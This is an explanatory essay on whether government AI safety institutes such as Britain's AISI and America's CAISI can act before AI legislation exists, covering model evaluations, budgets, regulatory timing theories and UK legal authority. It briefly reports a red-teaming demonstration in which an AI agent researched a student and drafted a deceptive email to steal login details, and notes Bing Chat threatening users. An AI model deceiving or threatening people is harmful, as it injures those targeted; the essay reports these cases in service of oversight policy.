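# Can an AI safety institute act before AI legislation exists? Institutional capacity and the timing of regulation

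## What safety institutes are and what it means to act before legislation

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

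Most of these institutes started work without AI-specific legislation, meaning statutes written to govern AI developers or systems. Whether an institute can act without such legislation depends on what "act" means. It can mean testing models, publishing the findings, advising governments and developers, or drafting testing methods and technical standards. It can also mean compelling a developer to hand over a model, or blocking a release. Compelling and blocking require legal power, and so a statute of some kind, though not necessarily one about AI. The other activities require money, skilled staff and, for much of the testing, a developer willing to cooperate.

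### What each kind of action requires

Some testing does not even require the developer's consent. When a company releases a model with open weights, anyone, including a government laboratory, can download the numerical parameters that make the model run and examine it. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June 2026, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Closed models are harder to test before their release, because the developer holds the only copy and can refuse to share it.

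An institute needs only the consent of whoever controls it to publish, so publication is also easy to stop. *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent by the Office of Senator Budd to two senior White House officials in June 2026, raised reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most capable ones available. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Unless a statute requires an institute to publish, the executive decides whether it does.

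Advice is the easiest thing for an institute to give, but its audience can easily ignore it. The AI Security Institute briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments on emerging capabilities, and works with AI companies on the safety and security of their models. The companies still make the final decision on releasing them. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, told developers that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback and was not responsible for their release decisions.

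Methods and standards work in a similar way. NIST staff help industry write voluntary standards, and AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that other researchers can run and adapt the same tests. A voluntary standard can become binding later if a legislature writes it into law or a large customer writes it into a contract, and by then the drafting will already be done.

A body with legal power to set and enforce binding requirements is a regulator, and AISI has always denied being one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a regulator able to demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or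 prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Although the committee finds the present arrangement inadequate, it would give these powers to a new statutory body and leave AISI to supply the technical evidence.

AISI and CAISI are non-statutory bodies, meaning that the executive created them and no legislation sets out their existence, duties or powers. AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a command paper, a policy statement that ministers present to Parliament without needing a vote. AISI's place in government is therefore loosely defined. AISI describes itself as part of DSIT, while the AI Security Institute entry on the government's main website places it in the Cabinet Office.

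Codification, or writing an existing body into statute, would settle such matters, but it need not give the body any power over developers. For example, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a proposed American statute, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would let CAISI continue its present work with more stability and slightly more money.

### Evaluations and access before release

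Most of what an institute does without a statute depends on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind resembles an exam. AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between models from 2021 and those from 2023. A government could use the same questions to measure a model's knowledge of biology before its developer releases it to the public.

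A model that answers textbook questions well may still be of little use to somebody trying to cause harm, who needs help with the practical steps. AISI therefore also planned what it called human uplift evaluations, which measure how much a malicious user gains from the model over existing tools such as internet search. In its early findings, models and web search gave users broadly the same information in many instances. In some specific uses, the model could coach a person and troubleshoot, which may have given an advantage over search. The models were also wrong often enough that they might have set a novice back.

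The institute's early list also includes red-teaming and agent evaluations. In red-teaming, experts in a field probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools such as a web browser and see how far it gets with a longer task on its own. In a 2023 demonstration that AISI prepared with the research organisation METR, an AI agent was told to steal a student's login details. It made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a deceptive email, but failed to finish setting up the email account it needed.

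Pre-deployment access lets an institute run such tests before a model's public release. The developer has to agree to it, and generally has to provide a working version of the model early enough for testers to learn something and for its own engineers to respond. The arrangement goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several governments and leading AI companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The American centre has the comparable task of establishing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

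This kind of access has limits even when the developer is generous. In early 2024 AISI said that it could not evaluate every released model and chose among them by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. It kept its methods confidential to stop anyone from preparing a model for the tests, and planned to publish only some of its results. It also said that its evaluations were not comprehensive and were not meant to designate any system as "safe". AISI's testers look for particular dangers with the time and access they have and report what they find, so a model that passes has not received a licence or a certificate.

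### The first institutes

The British institute grew out of a smaller team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The Prime Minister announced a permanent institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the responsible minister to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit, about seven months after the first public mention of a taskforce.

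The US also announced an institute that November and placed it within NIST. Japan set up its own in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, its Digital Trust Centre, and Canada, France and South Korea followed with new institutes. Unlike these institutes, the European Union's AI Office regulates under the EU AI Act as well as testing models. The EU set up the office in early 2024, while the act was nearing final adoption, and the act came into force that August.

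Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies without regulatory powers. All three also had a mandate (the task a body is given, and its limits) that covered the safety of advanced AI, not AI policy as a whole. The institutes otherwise differed a good deal. By October 2024, only the British one had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and Japan's had announced that it would draw on the work of others and do no research and development of its own.

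Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory power as partly an advantage. A body that cannot issue fines or bans can skip much of the procedure a regulator must follow to be fair, and it attracts less political conflict. It can also stay small and hire specialists. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. The three analysts offer this assessment as opinion, and the institutes were less than a year old when they wrote it.

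They think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refused might face stronger enforcement later. If that is right, an institute may be able to act before a law exists partly because companies believe that one could come, and voluntary access could weaken if they stopped believing it.

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February (OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change to January) and put more emphasis on cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI's work shifted towards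 national security and foreign AI systems.

The American centre now has a third name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, and by November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older abbreviation remains in use, including on the centre's own web page. The centre's current tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which differs considerably from the safety mandate that Araujo and colleagues described. Their finding about powers still holds, however, because the centre continues to work through voluntary agreements and standards.

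### Money and staff

If most of an institute's work depends on resources and not on law, its budget is a good indication of what it can do. The published budget figures for AISI and CAISI vary, mainly because they include different things.

| Body | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | Funding per financial year | AI Security Institute |
| AISI | More than 100 | Technical staff only, without policy, operations and strategy teams | AI Security Institute |
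| CAISI | $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | FedScoop |
| CAISI | About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan | IFP |
| CAISI | About a dozen | Staff in October 2024, before it became CAISI | Araujo and colleagues |

AISI has resources beyond its yearly £66 million, such as priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026, but as a single sum, so it cannot simply be added to the yearly figure. The staff has also grown quickly, from two dozen researchers in February 2024.

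FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the US centre's $10 million for 2026 equalled what it had received in each of the two previous years. The higher figure of $15 million comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argues for a larger CAISI. IFP adds a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan predates CAISI and had a narrower purpose, mainly helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, so $10 million is the better measure of the centre's regular income and $15 million of what it had available to spend in 2026.

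Comparisons depend on whether the loan is counted. The Associated Press uses the $10 million figure and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Including the loan raises the share to a little under a fifth. CAISI's budget is much smaller on either count, although most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States.

IFP also estimated that a minimal version of CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year, and that one equipped for all its assigned tasks would need $84 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to the estimate for the minimal version. Much of the expense is staff. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts.

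## Theories of when to regulate and what early testing capacity adds

Governments that hire testers before deciding what AI law to pass are judging that a later law, written with better information, will be worth the wait. Scholars of technology argued over that judgement for decades before anyone built a safety institute. Of their two best-known ideas, the pacing problem is a reason to legislate quickly, while the Collingridge dilemma is a reason to expect that quick laws will be poor.

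### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, collects essays on the subject. In the introduction, Andrew Askland observes that rules for information technology often fit the technology as it exists at one moment and are soon out of date.

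Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues in his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is accelerating while the law is, if anything, slowing down. He points to deadlocked legislatures, increasingly rigid regulatory procedures and courts that take years. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

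American food law shows how a rule can become obsolete. In 1958, when scientists thought few substances caused cancer, Congress banned any food additive found to cause it in people or animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. Courts have trouble keeping up too. An American appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged anticompetitive conduct six years after the fact, which the judges said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

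Slow lawmaking also has benefits. People and businesses can plan around a law that rarely changes, and a rule written too early can lock in an inferior technology. Marchant himself thought in 2011 that it was too soon to regulate nanotechnology, because nobody could yet predict how it would develop or even define it well.

### How far AI moved while the EU legislated

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, about 63 months later. One way to judge that delay is to count how many times AI capabilities doubled during it. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

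METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019. At that rate, there are just under ten doublings in the EU's 63 months (about 1,930 days), or a roughly 900-fold rise. METR's doubling time since 2024 is shorter, at 89 days, and using it from January 2024 onwards raises the count to nearly 16. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at about four months, which gives about 13 doublings.

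All three counts involve some extrapolation, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026. Even without extrapolation, the measured time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later. That is about eight doublings in little more than half of the EU's 63 months.

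The EU's law was not necessarily out of date when enforcement began, because a legislature can write a law to outlast particular models. A duty to assess risks, report serious incidents or protect a model from theft applies just as well to a system whose time horizon has doubled ten times. The American food law aged badly because Congress had written a scientific assumption into it. Lawmakers can avoid this by stating general principles and leaving the details to a regulator, by giving a law an expiry date, or by requiring regular reviews. California officials reviewed the state's 1990 rule on zero-emission vehicles every two years. The reviews led to repeated delays and much uncertainty for manufacturers, but they let the state adjust the rule as it learned what was feasible.

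The 63 months also include time that lawmakers gave companies to prepare, since the act came into force two years before these enforcement powers did. The time horizon measures how long a task a model can manage, not how dangerous the model is. The arithmetic supports the narrower conclusion that what legislators know about AI when they start drafting will be badly out of date by the time anyone enforces the law, so somebody has to keep that knowledge current.

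### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why it is difficult to make up for slow lawmaking by starting earlier. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), cite a more exact version of the early difficulty, which is that society does not yet know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it.

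A technology becomes harder to control over time because firms invest in it, workers train for it, and customers come to depend on it, so more people stand to lose from restrictions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the dilemma as a tension between knowledge of the risk and the capacity to control it, both of which society needs at the same time.

The article points out that history contradicts a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make every technology ungovernable. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later. Regulators could do this because the pollutants were familiar, even though the cars were new, and because the damage built up slowly enough to leave time for legislation. The article warns that regulating afterwards works only where the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible.

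Civil nuclear power succeeded for other reasons. Its worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, but there are few plants, competent organisations run them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Advanced AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies develop the leading models. In other respects it looks more like the article's difficult cases, such as those where capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, or where risks depend on how people respond to an innovation.

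The same article breaks the capacity to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A safety institute can supply technical competence and some administrative capacity, and it can provide knowledge early, while change is still easy. Only a legislature can supply new legal authority. An institute therefore eases the early half of the dilemma much more than the late half, and businesses keep building products around the models while its staff test them.

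Genus and Stirling list the strategies Collingridge recommended for escaping his dilemma without relying on better forecasting. These include keeping options open, managing entrenchment (the way a technology becomes embedded in everything around it), and making decisions "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little cost. A non-statutory institute does well by this standard, because a government can set one up in months and change its work as the technology changes. But a government can undo a good decision just as easily. CAISI, for example, stopped publishing its research without any change in the law.

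### The case for building capacity first

Two years before the first safety institute, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build permanent teams to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer whose products such teams would examine.

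Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to track changes. A government might measure how accurately a system recognises faces, for example, and then monitor whether accuracy is improving faster than fairness. They compare monitoring AI with tracking inflation, which governments do continuously because they could not manage an economy without the statistics. For AI, governments mostly called in experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

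One example of measurement leading to action without new law comes from facial recognition. In 2018 Gender Shades, an academic project that built on a dataset and method from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The publicity persuaded IBM to update its product. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems in 2019 and found significant differences between demographic groups. This is only one case, though, and the fault was one that customers could understand and object to. A model's ability to help somebody design a weapon would put much less commercial pressure on its developer.

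Whittlestone and Clark want government to do much of this work itself, so that policymakers choose the questions and the public sector develops its own experts. They expect this to make regulation faster and better informed. A government that already measures AI systems knows which companies matter and where progress is quickest, and it can check whether products comply with a new rule. It can also help define the tests a law relies on, instead of leaving companies to "mark their own work".

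The two predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, officials would know less and less compared with companies, and surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also predicted that companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests. Britain's experience cannot confirm or refute these forecasts, because Britain did build an institute.

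Whittlestone and Clark also warn that a government might fund a measurement body that has no link to the right departments and produces information nobody needs for a decision. They therefore recommend starting with small pilot projects, each meant to help a specific official with a specific problem.

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments analyse whatever an ordinary customer could buy, and they expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. A team doing this needs no one's permission, whereas AISI and CAISI need companies' permission to test models before release. Whittlestone and Clark's argument that capacity can come before law is therefore strongest for public research and released products, and weaker for pre-release testing, which these institutes are best known for.

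Winter and Bullock later give the argument more urgency in *Radical Optionality*, applying the pacing problem to transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. They want governments to preserve as many future choices as possible. *Radical Optionality* describes a choice between acting too early, on incomplete information, and acting too late for meaningful governance. Winter and Bullock recommend building governing capacity now because they consider it worthwhile whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

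*The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that governments must track capabilities early, but asks for more than voluntary testing can deliver. For instance, officials would need to know about a system that could automate AI research before a company built it. The paper calls for, at a minimum, mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, with protection for employees who report wrongdoing. It also acknowledges that threat models, or detailed accounts of how AI could cause harm, are at an early stage, and that standard tests often miss important capabilities. An institute may therefore lack both the information it needs and reliable ways to interpret it.

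### Whether to wait for evidence

Almost everyone in this debate wants better evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that any policy that commits a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

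Supporters of this view argue that strict rules are costly, and that those costs are wasted if a government misjudges the risk. They often ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. AISI's early comparison of models with web search shows why this is a sensible question, because a rule against a model's answers would achieve little if people could already find similar information online.

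Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed, so a government that waits for it will consistently overlook certain dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a clean record can be misleading. The shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

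Industry has also used uncertainty to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe how companies facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change demanded more proof and funded research that cast doubt on the risks. They also object that the 2024 article did not list the commercial affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The article later gained a general note that some authors had other affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, but it does not show that the article's standard of evidence is wrong.

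Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

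Companies may have good reasons not to look for risks in their products if no rule requires them to. Lawyers advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products because opponents can later use those documents in court. A government that relies on companies to document risks voluntarily may therefore wait a long time for that information.

Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would generate evidence, starting with a government institute to study risks and evaluate systems. Most of the others would place requirements on developers, such as independent risk assessments or incident reports. On this view, an institute is a good start, but most of the work lies in adopting the other policies. In February 2025, by Casper and colleagues' count, Britain and Canada each had an institute and none of the other 14 policies, while the EU had at least partly adopted all but one.

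Their case is weaker on costs. They call the burden of registering a model practically negligible but do not measure it. They argue that broader duties are manageable because the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work, but this is little evidence that smaller companies could manage them. They also consider the objection that disclosure could lead to stricter regulation later. They answer that this would mean the information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

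The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want public testing capacity and some compulsory disclosure. By 2025 supporters of evidence-based policy, including Bommasani, were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure from large developers and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also favoured "if-then" plans, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to particular evidence. The remaining dispute is over how much proof a government needs before it restricts what a company can build or release.

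### A formal model of learning and adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what a government should do about a new technology while society is still learning how risky it is. In their model, many sectors can each adopt the technology, which raises productivity growth but may cause serious damage through misuse. Firms choose how quickly to adopt it but do not bear all of the damage.

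In the model, the best adoption path for society is gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Going slowly sacrifices some productivity, but it limits how much of the economy is exposed before the risk is better understood. Without regulation, firms make inefficient adoption choices because part of the damage falls on others.

Surprisingly, Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology more slowly the faster it improves, if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Faster growth then increases the potential loss along with the benefit, which justifies more caution while society is still learning.

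In their model, a single rule for the whole economy helps but is generally not the best policy, because sectors differ. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred combination as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Their conclusions are tentative and depend on the assumption that harm grows with productivity. Without that assumption, the argument for slowing down a faster technology would not hold.

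Another economist, Joshua Gans, reaches a different conclusion about timing. In his model, rules that apply after harm occurs, especially legal liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability works best when a court can identify who caused the harm and make them pay for it. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company responsible owns.

Both approaches make the value of regulation depend on what society knows. A testing institute could add to that knowledge because it can learn something about a model's dangers before the public uses the model. Whether that knowledge is worth waiting for depends on how good the tests are and how long the law takes to follow.

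### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not estimate the risk of any real model.

Suppose a new model has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it causes a loss of 100 over some period. A strict rule prevents all of this harm but causes a loss of 20. Never regulating then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, compared with 20 for regulating immediately, so without further information the government should regulate.

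Now suppose that an institute can test the model first. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the government regulates only if the result is positive. Ignoring the cost of testing, there are two expenses even if the law follows instantly:

- The test misses a dangerous model with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which costs 0.06 × 100 = 6.
- The test is positive with probability (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31, and the rule then costs 0.31 × 20 = 6.2.

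The total is 12.2, well below the 20 for regulating at once. The saving comes from leaving most safe models alone.

A law does not follow instantly, however. Let *d* be the share of the period that passes before the rule takes effect, and let *v* be the share of the needed precautions that developers take voluntarily during that time, at the same cost as the rule. For a fraction *d* × (1 − *v*) of the period's precautions, nobody is doing what the rule would require. This has two effects after a positive test. The model is both dangerous and flagged with probability 0.24, so the gap adds expected harm of 24 × *d* × (1 − *v*). It also saves the cost of the missing precautions, which is 6.2 × *d* × (1 − *v*). The difference between 24 and 6.2 is 17.8, so the expected cost of testing first is:

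12.2 + 17.8 × *d* × (1 − *v*)

Regulating immediately costs 20, so testing first becomes the worse choice once 17.8 × *d* × (1 − *v*) exceeds 7.8, that is, when *d* × (1 − *v*) exceeds about 0.44.

| Policy | Delay (*d*) | Voluntary precautions (*v*) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | – | – | 30 |
| Regulate now | – | – | 20 |
| Test first, rule follows at once | 0 | Any | 12.2 |
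| Test first, rule takes half the period | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| Test first, rule takes half the period | 0.5 | 0 | 21.1 |
| Test first, rule never arrives | 1 | 0.5 | 21.1 |
| Test first, rule never arrives | 1 | 0 | 30 |

If the rule never arrives and developers take no voluntary precautions, the outcome with testing is the same as never regulating. An institute with no law behind it can work better than an immediate rule, but only if developers voluntarily take more than about 56% of the needed precautions.

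If developers take no voluntary precautions, the rule has to arrive within the first 44% of the period. A law that took as long as the EU's 63 months would arrive in time only if the period lasted more than 12 years. If developers took half of the precautions before the rule arrived, a period of about six years would be long enough.

The results are sensitive to the quality of the test. If it caught 60% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the threshold would fall from 0.44 to about 0.23, and below about 48%, testing first would lose even with no delay. The cost of the rule matters even more. If the rule cost 10 and worked equally well, the threshold would drop to about 0.04, leaving almost no reason to wait. This fits Casper and colleagues' distinction between expensive restrictions, where waiting for evidence makes most sense, and cheap requirements, where it makes least sense. However,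 a cheap requirement such as registration would not remove all of the harm.

A government could achieve the lowest cost in the table, 12.2, by combining testing with legislation. A legislature could pass a law in advance that applies strict duties only to models that fail a test. The duties would then apply as soon as a model failed, much as in an if-then plan. Testing first has a higher cost in this example only because the government starts writing the law after seeing the result.

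The calculation treats the delay and the voluntary precautions as independent, but companies may cooperate partly because they expect a law, so a longer delay could also mean fewer precautions. It also treats the delay as fixed, although an institute might shorten it by preparing technical groundwork or lengthen it by giving politicians an excuse to wait. Finally, it assumes that the developer hands over the model and that the model behaves the same in testing as in use.

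Finally, the example spreads harm evenly over the period and assumes that a late rule prevents whatever harm remains. If the harm came instead from a single irreversible disaster in the first few months, a later rule would be worthless and the case for acting early would be stronger. A mistaken rule could also be hard to repeal, which would strengthen the case for testing first.

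## What the law lets an institute do without an AI statute

The British and American governments can both lawfully test AI models without an AI statute. In Britain, the authority comes from powers that ministers hold without legislation, annual funding from Parliament and probably a 1965 act on scientific research. In the United States, it comes from general statutes on standards and research, and from annual funding from Congress. These sources of authority don't let an institute give orders to a developer. Other public bodies can give such orders under laws such as those on exports and personal data, but those laws cover only some of the risks that institutes test for.

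### How British ministers create a body without an act

British ministers have three sources of power: acts of Parliament, the royal prerogative (historic powers of the Crown, such as making treaties) and the common law, which judges have developed through their decisions. The common law treats the Crown as a legal person that can hire staff, rent offices and sign contracts. Ministers do these things on the Crown's behalf without needing a new act each time, and setting up a research team inside a department requires little else.

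The best-known account of these powers is a 1945 memorandum by Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief drafter of bills. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013) explains that Ram was contrasting ministers with statutory corporations, which have only the powers an act gives them. A corporation reads its act to learn what it is allowed to do, Ram wrote, while a department reads the statutes to learn what it is forbidden to do. The Treasury later took this to mean that ministers can do anything a private person can do unless legislation limits them. This claim is known as the "Ram doctrine".

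The committee called the doctrine inaccurate and said that people should stop using the phrase. Unlike a private person, who may act irrationally and spend their own money as they like, a minister spends public money and must comply with human rights law and the courts' standards of fair and rational decision-making. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, told the committee that Whitehall's version of Ram's advice was "a fabrication". The Treasury's rulebook for departments, *Managing Public Money*, still contains a similar claim. Its revised second chapter, issued with HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), begins with the statement that ministers may generally do anything legislation does not prohibit or limit, then sets strict conditions on spending.

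Judges disagree about how far the common-law powers extend. In *ex parte C* (2000), the Court of Appeal ruled that the health secretary could, without statutory authority, keep a list of people unsuitable to work with children, because a private person could lawfully keep one. Keeping the list did not in itself interfere with anyone's rights. In the *Shrewsbury* case (2008), the same court followed that ruling and upheld a minister's decision to start reorganising local councils before Parliament had passed the relevant powers. But one of the judges, Lord Justice Carnwath, doubted the comparison with private people. He thought the Crown could use its powers only for the public benefit and for recognisably governmental purposes.

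AISI's testing is probably lawful on either a broad or a narrow view of ministers' common law powers. METR and other private organisations test models with developers' permission, so on the broad view, a minister can do the same under *ex parte C*. Assessing a dangerous technology is also an obvious governmental purpose. Some lawyers take the narrower view that the common law only lets ministers support functions they already have under statute or prerogative. Even then, the government could point to its statutory function of carrying out scientific research.

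Ministers can also move such a body between departments. In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and engagement with the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Because AISI had no statute, Parliament did not have to amend one first.

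### The 1932 agreement and an institute in its fourth year

Creating a body is easier than paying for it indefinitely. Every year Parliament passes a Supply and Appropriation Act, which authorises each department's spending in broad terms. In principle the act could cover almost anything, but members of Parliament get little chance to examine any one activity when they vote on a whole department's budget. In 1932 the Treasury therefore agreed with the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises government spending, that for continuing functions "the powers and duties to be exercised should be defined by specific statute".

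HM Treasury allows exceptions for routine administration, for matters under prerogative powers and for projects that are modest or temporary. A temporary project can last no more than two years in total, and a modest one can cost no more than £2.75 million a year. Both need the Treasury's explicit consent. Under the rules, a department cannot use the two years to run a permanent service while it waits for legislation.

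AISI exceeds both limits. It entered its fourth year in November 2026, and its yearly funding of £66 million is 24 times the ceiling for a modest project. If its only authority were the annual vote of money, the institute would be very hard to reconcile with the 1932 agreement.

However, the government probably has a more specific authority. Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets the Secretary of State, with the Treasury's consent, use money approved by Parliament for "carrying on or supporting scientific research", and for publicising and applying the results. The standard grant agreement for AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, cites this section as its legal basis. Recipients sign the agreement with DSIT because AISI is part of that department and not a separate legal person.

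It is reasonable to infer that the government relies on the same section for AISI's own testing, although the grant agreement does not establish this. Measuring what a model can do and publishing the results is scientific research in the ordinary sense. Briefing ministers is routine departmental business and needs no special act. The institute's work with companies to improve their safeguards before a release is the weakest fit, although the act also covers "furthering the practical application" of research.

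AISI can therefore probably satisfy the letter of the 1932 agreement. It satisfies the purpose less well, because MPs in 1965 were not deciding whether Britain should have a permanent AI testing body, what it should test or whom it should report to. The move to the Cabinet Office adds a technical complication, because section 5 gives the power to "the Secretary of State". In law that means any minister with that title, and the minister who runs the Cabinet Office has often had a different title. The government can fix this by having a Secretary of State approve the spending or by formally transferring the power.

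The consequences of breaking the 1932 agreement would be more political than legal. The Constitution Committee called the agreement a "self-denying ordinance", a limit the Treasury places on itself. If a minister insists on spending that breaks the rules, the department's most senior official must ask for a written instruction and send a copy to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's accounts. The Public Accounts Committee can then question the official in public. Officials received 37 such instructions between 1997 and the Constitution Committee's inquiry.

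The spending rules make it easier to set up a research institute than a regulator before legislation passes. Until Parliament passes a bill, a department can normally spend money on the new functions it would create only if the need is urgent, the bill has passed its main debate and vote in the Commons, and it is virtually certain to become law soon. A government therefore could not spend three years building an AI licensing authority in the hope of legislating later, but it could spend that time building a laboratory because it already has the authority to do research.

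### Why the courts can still review a body with no statute

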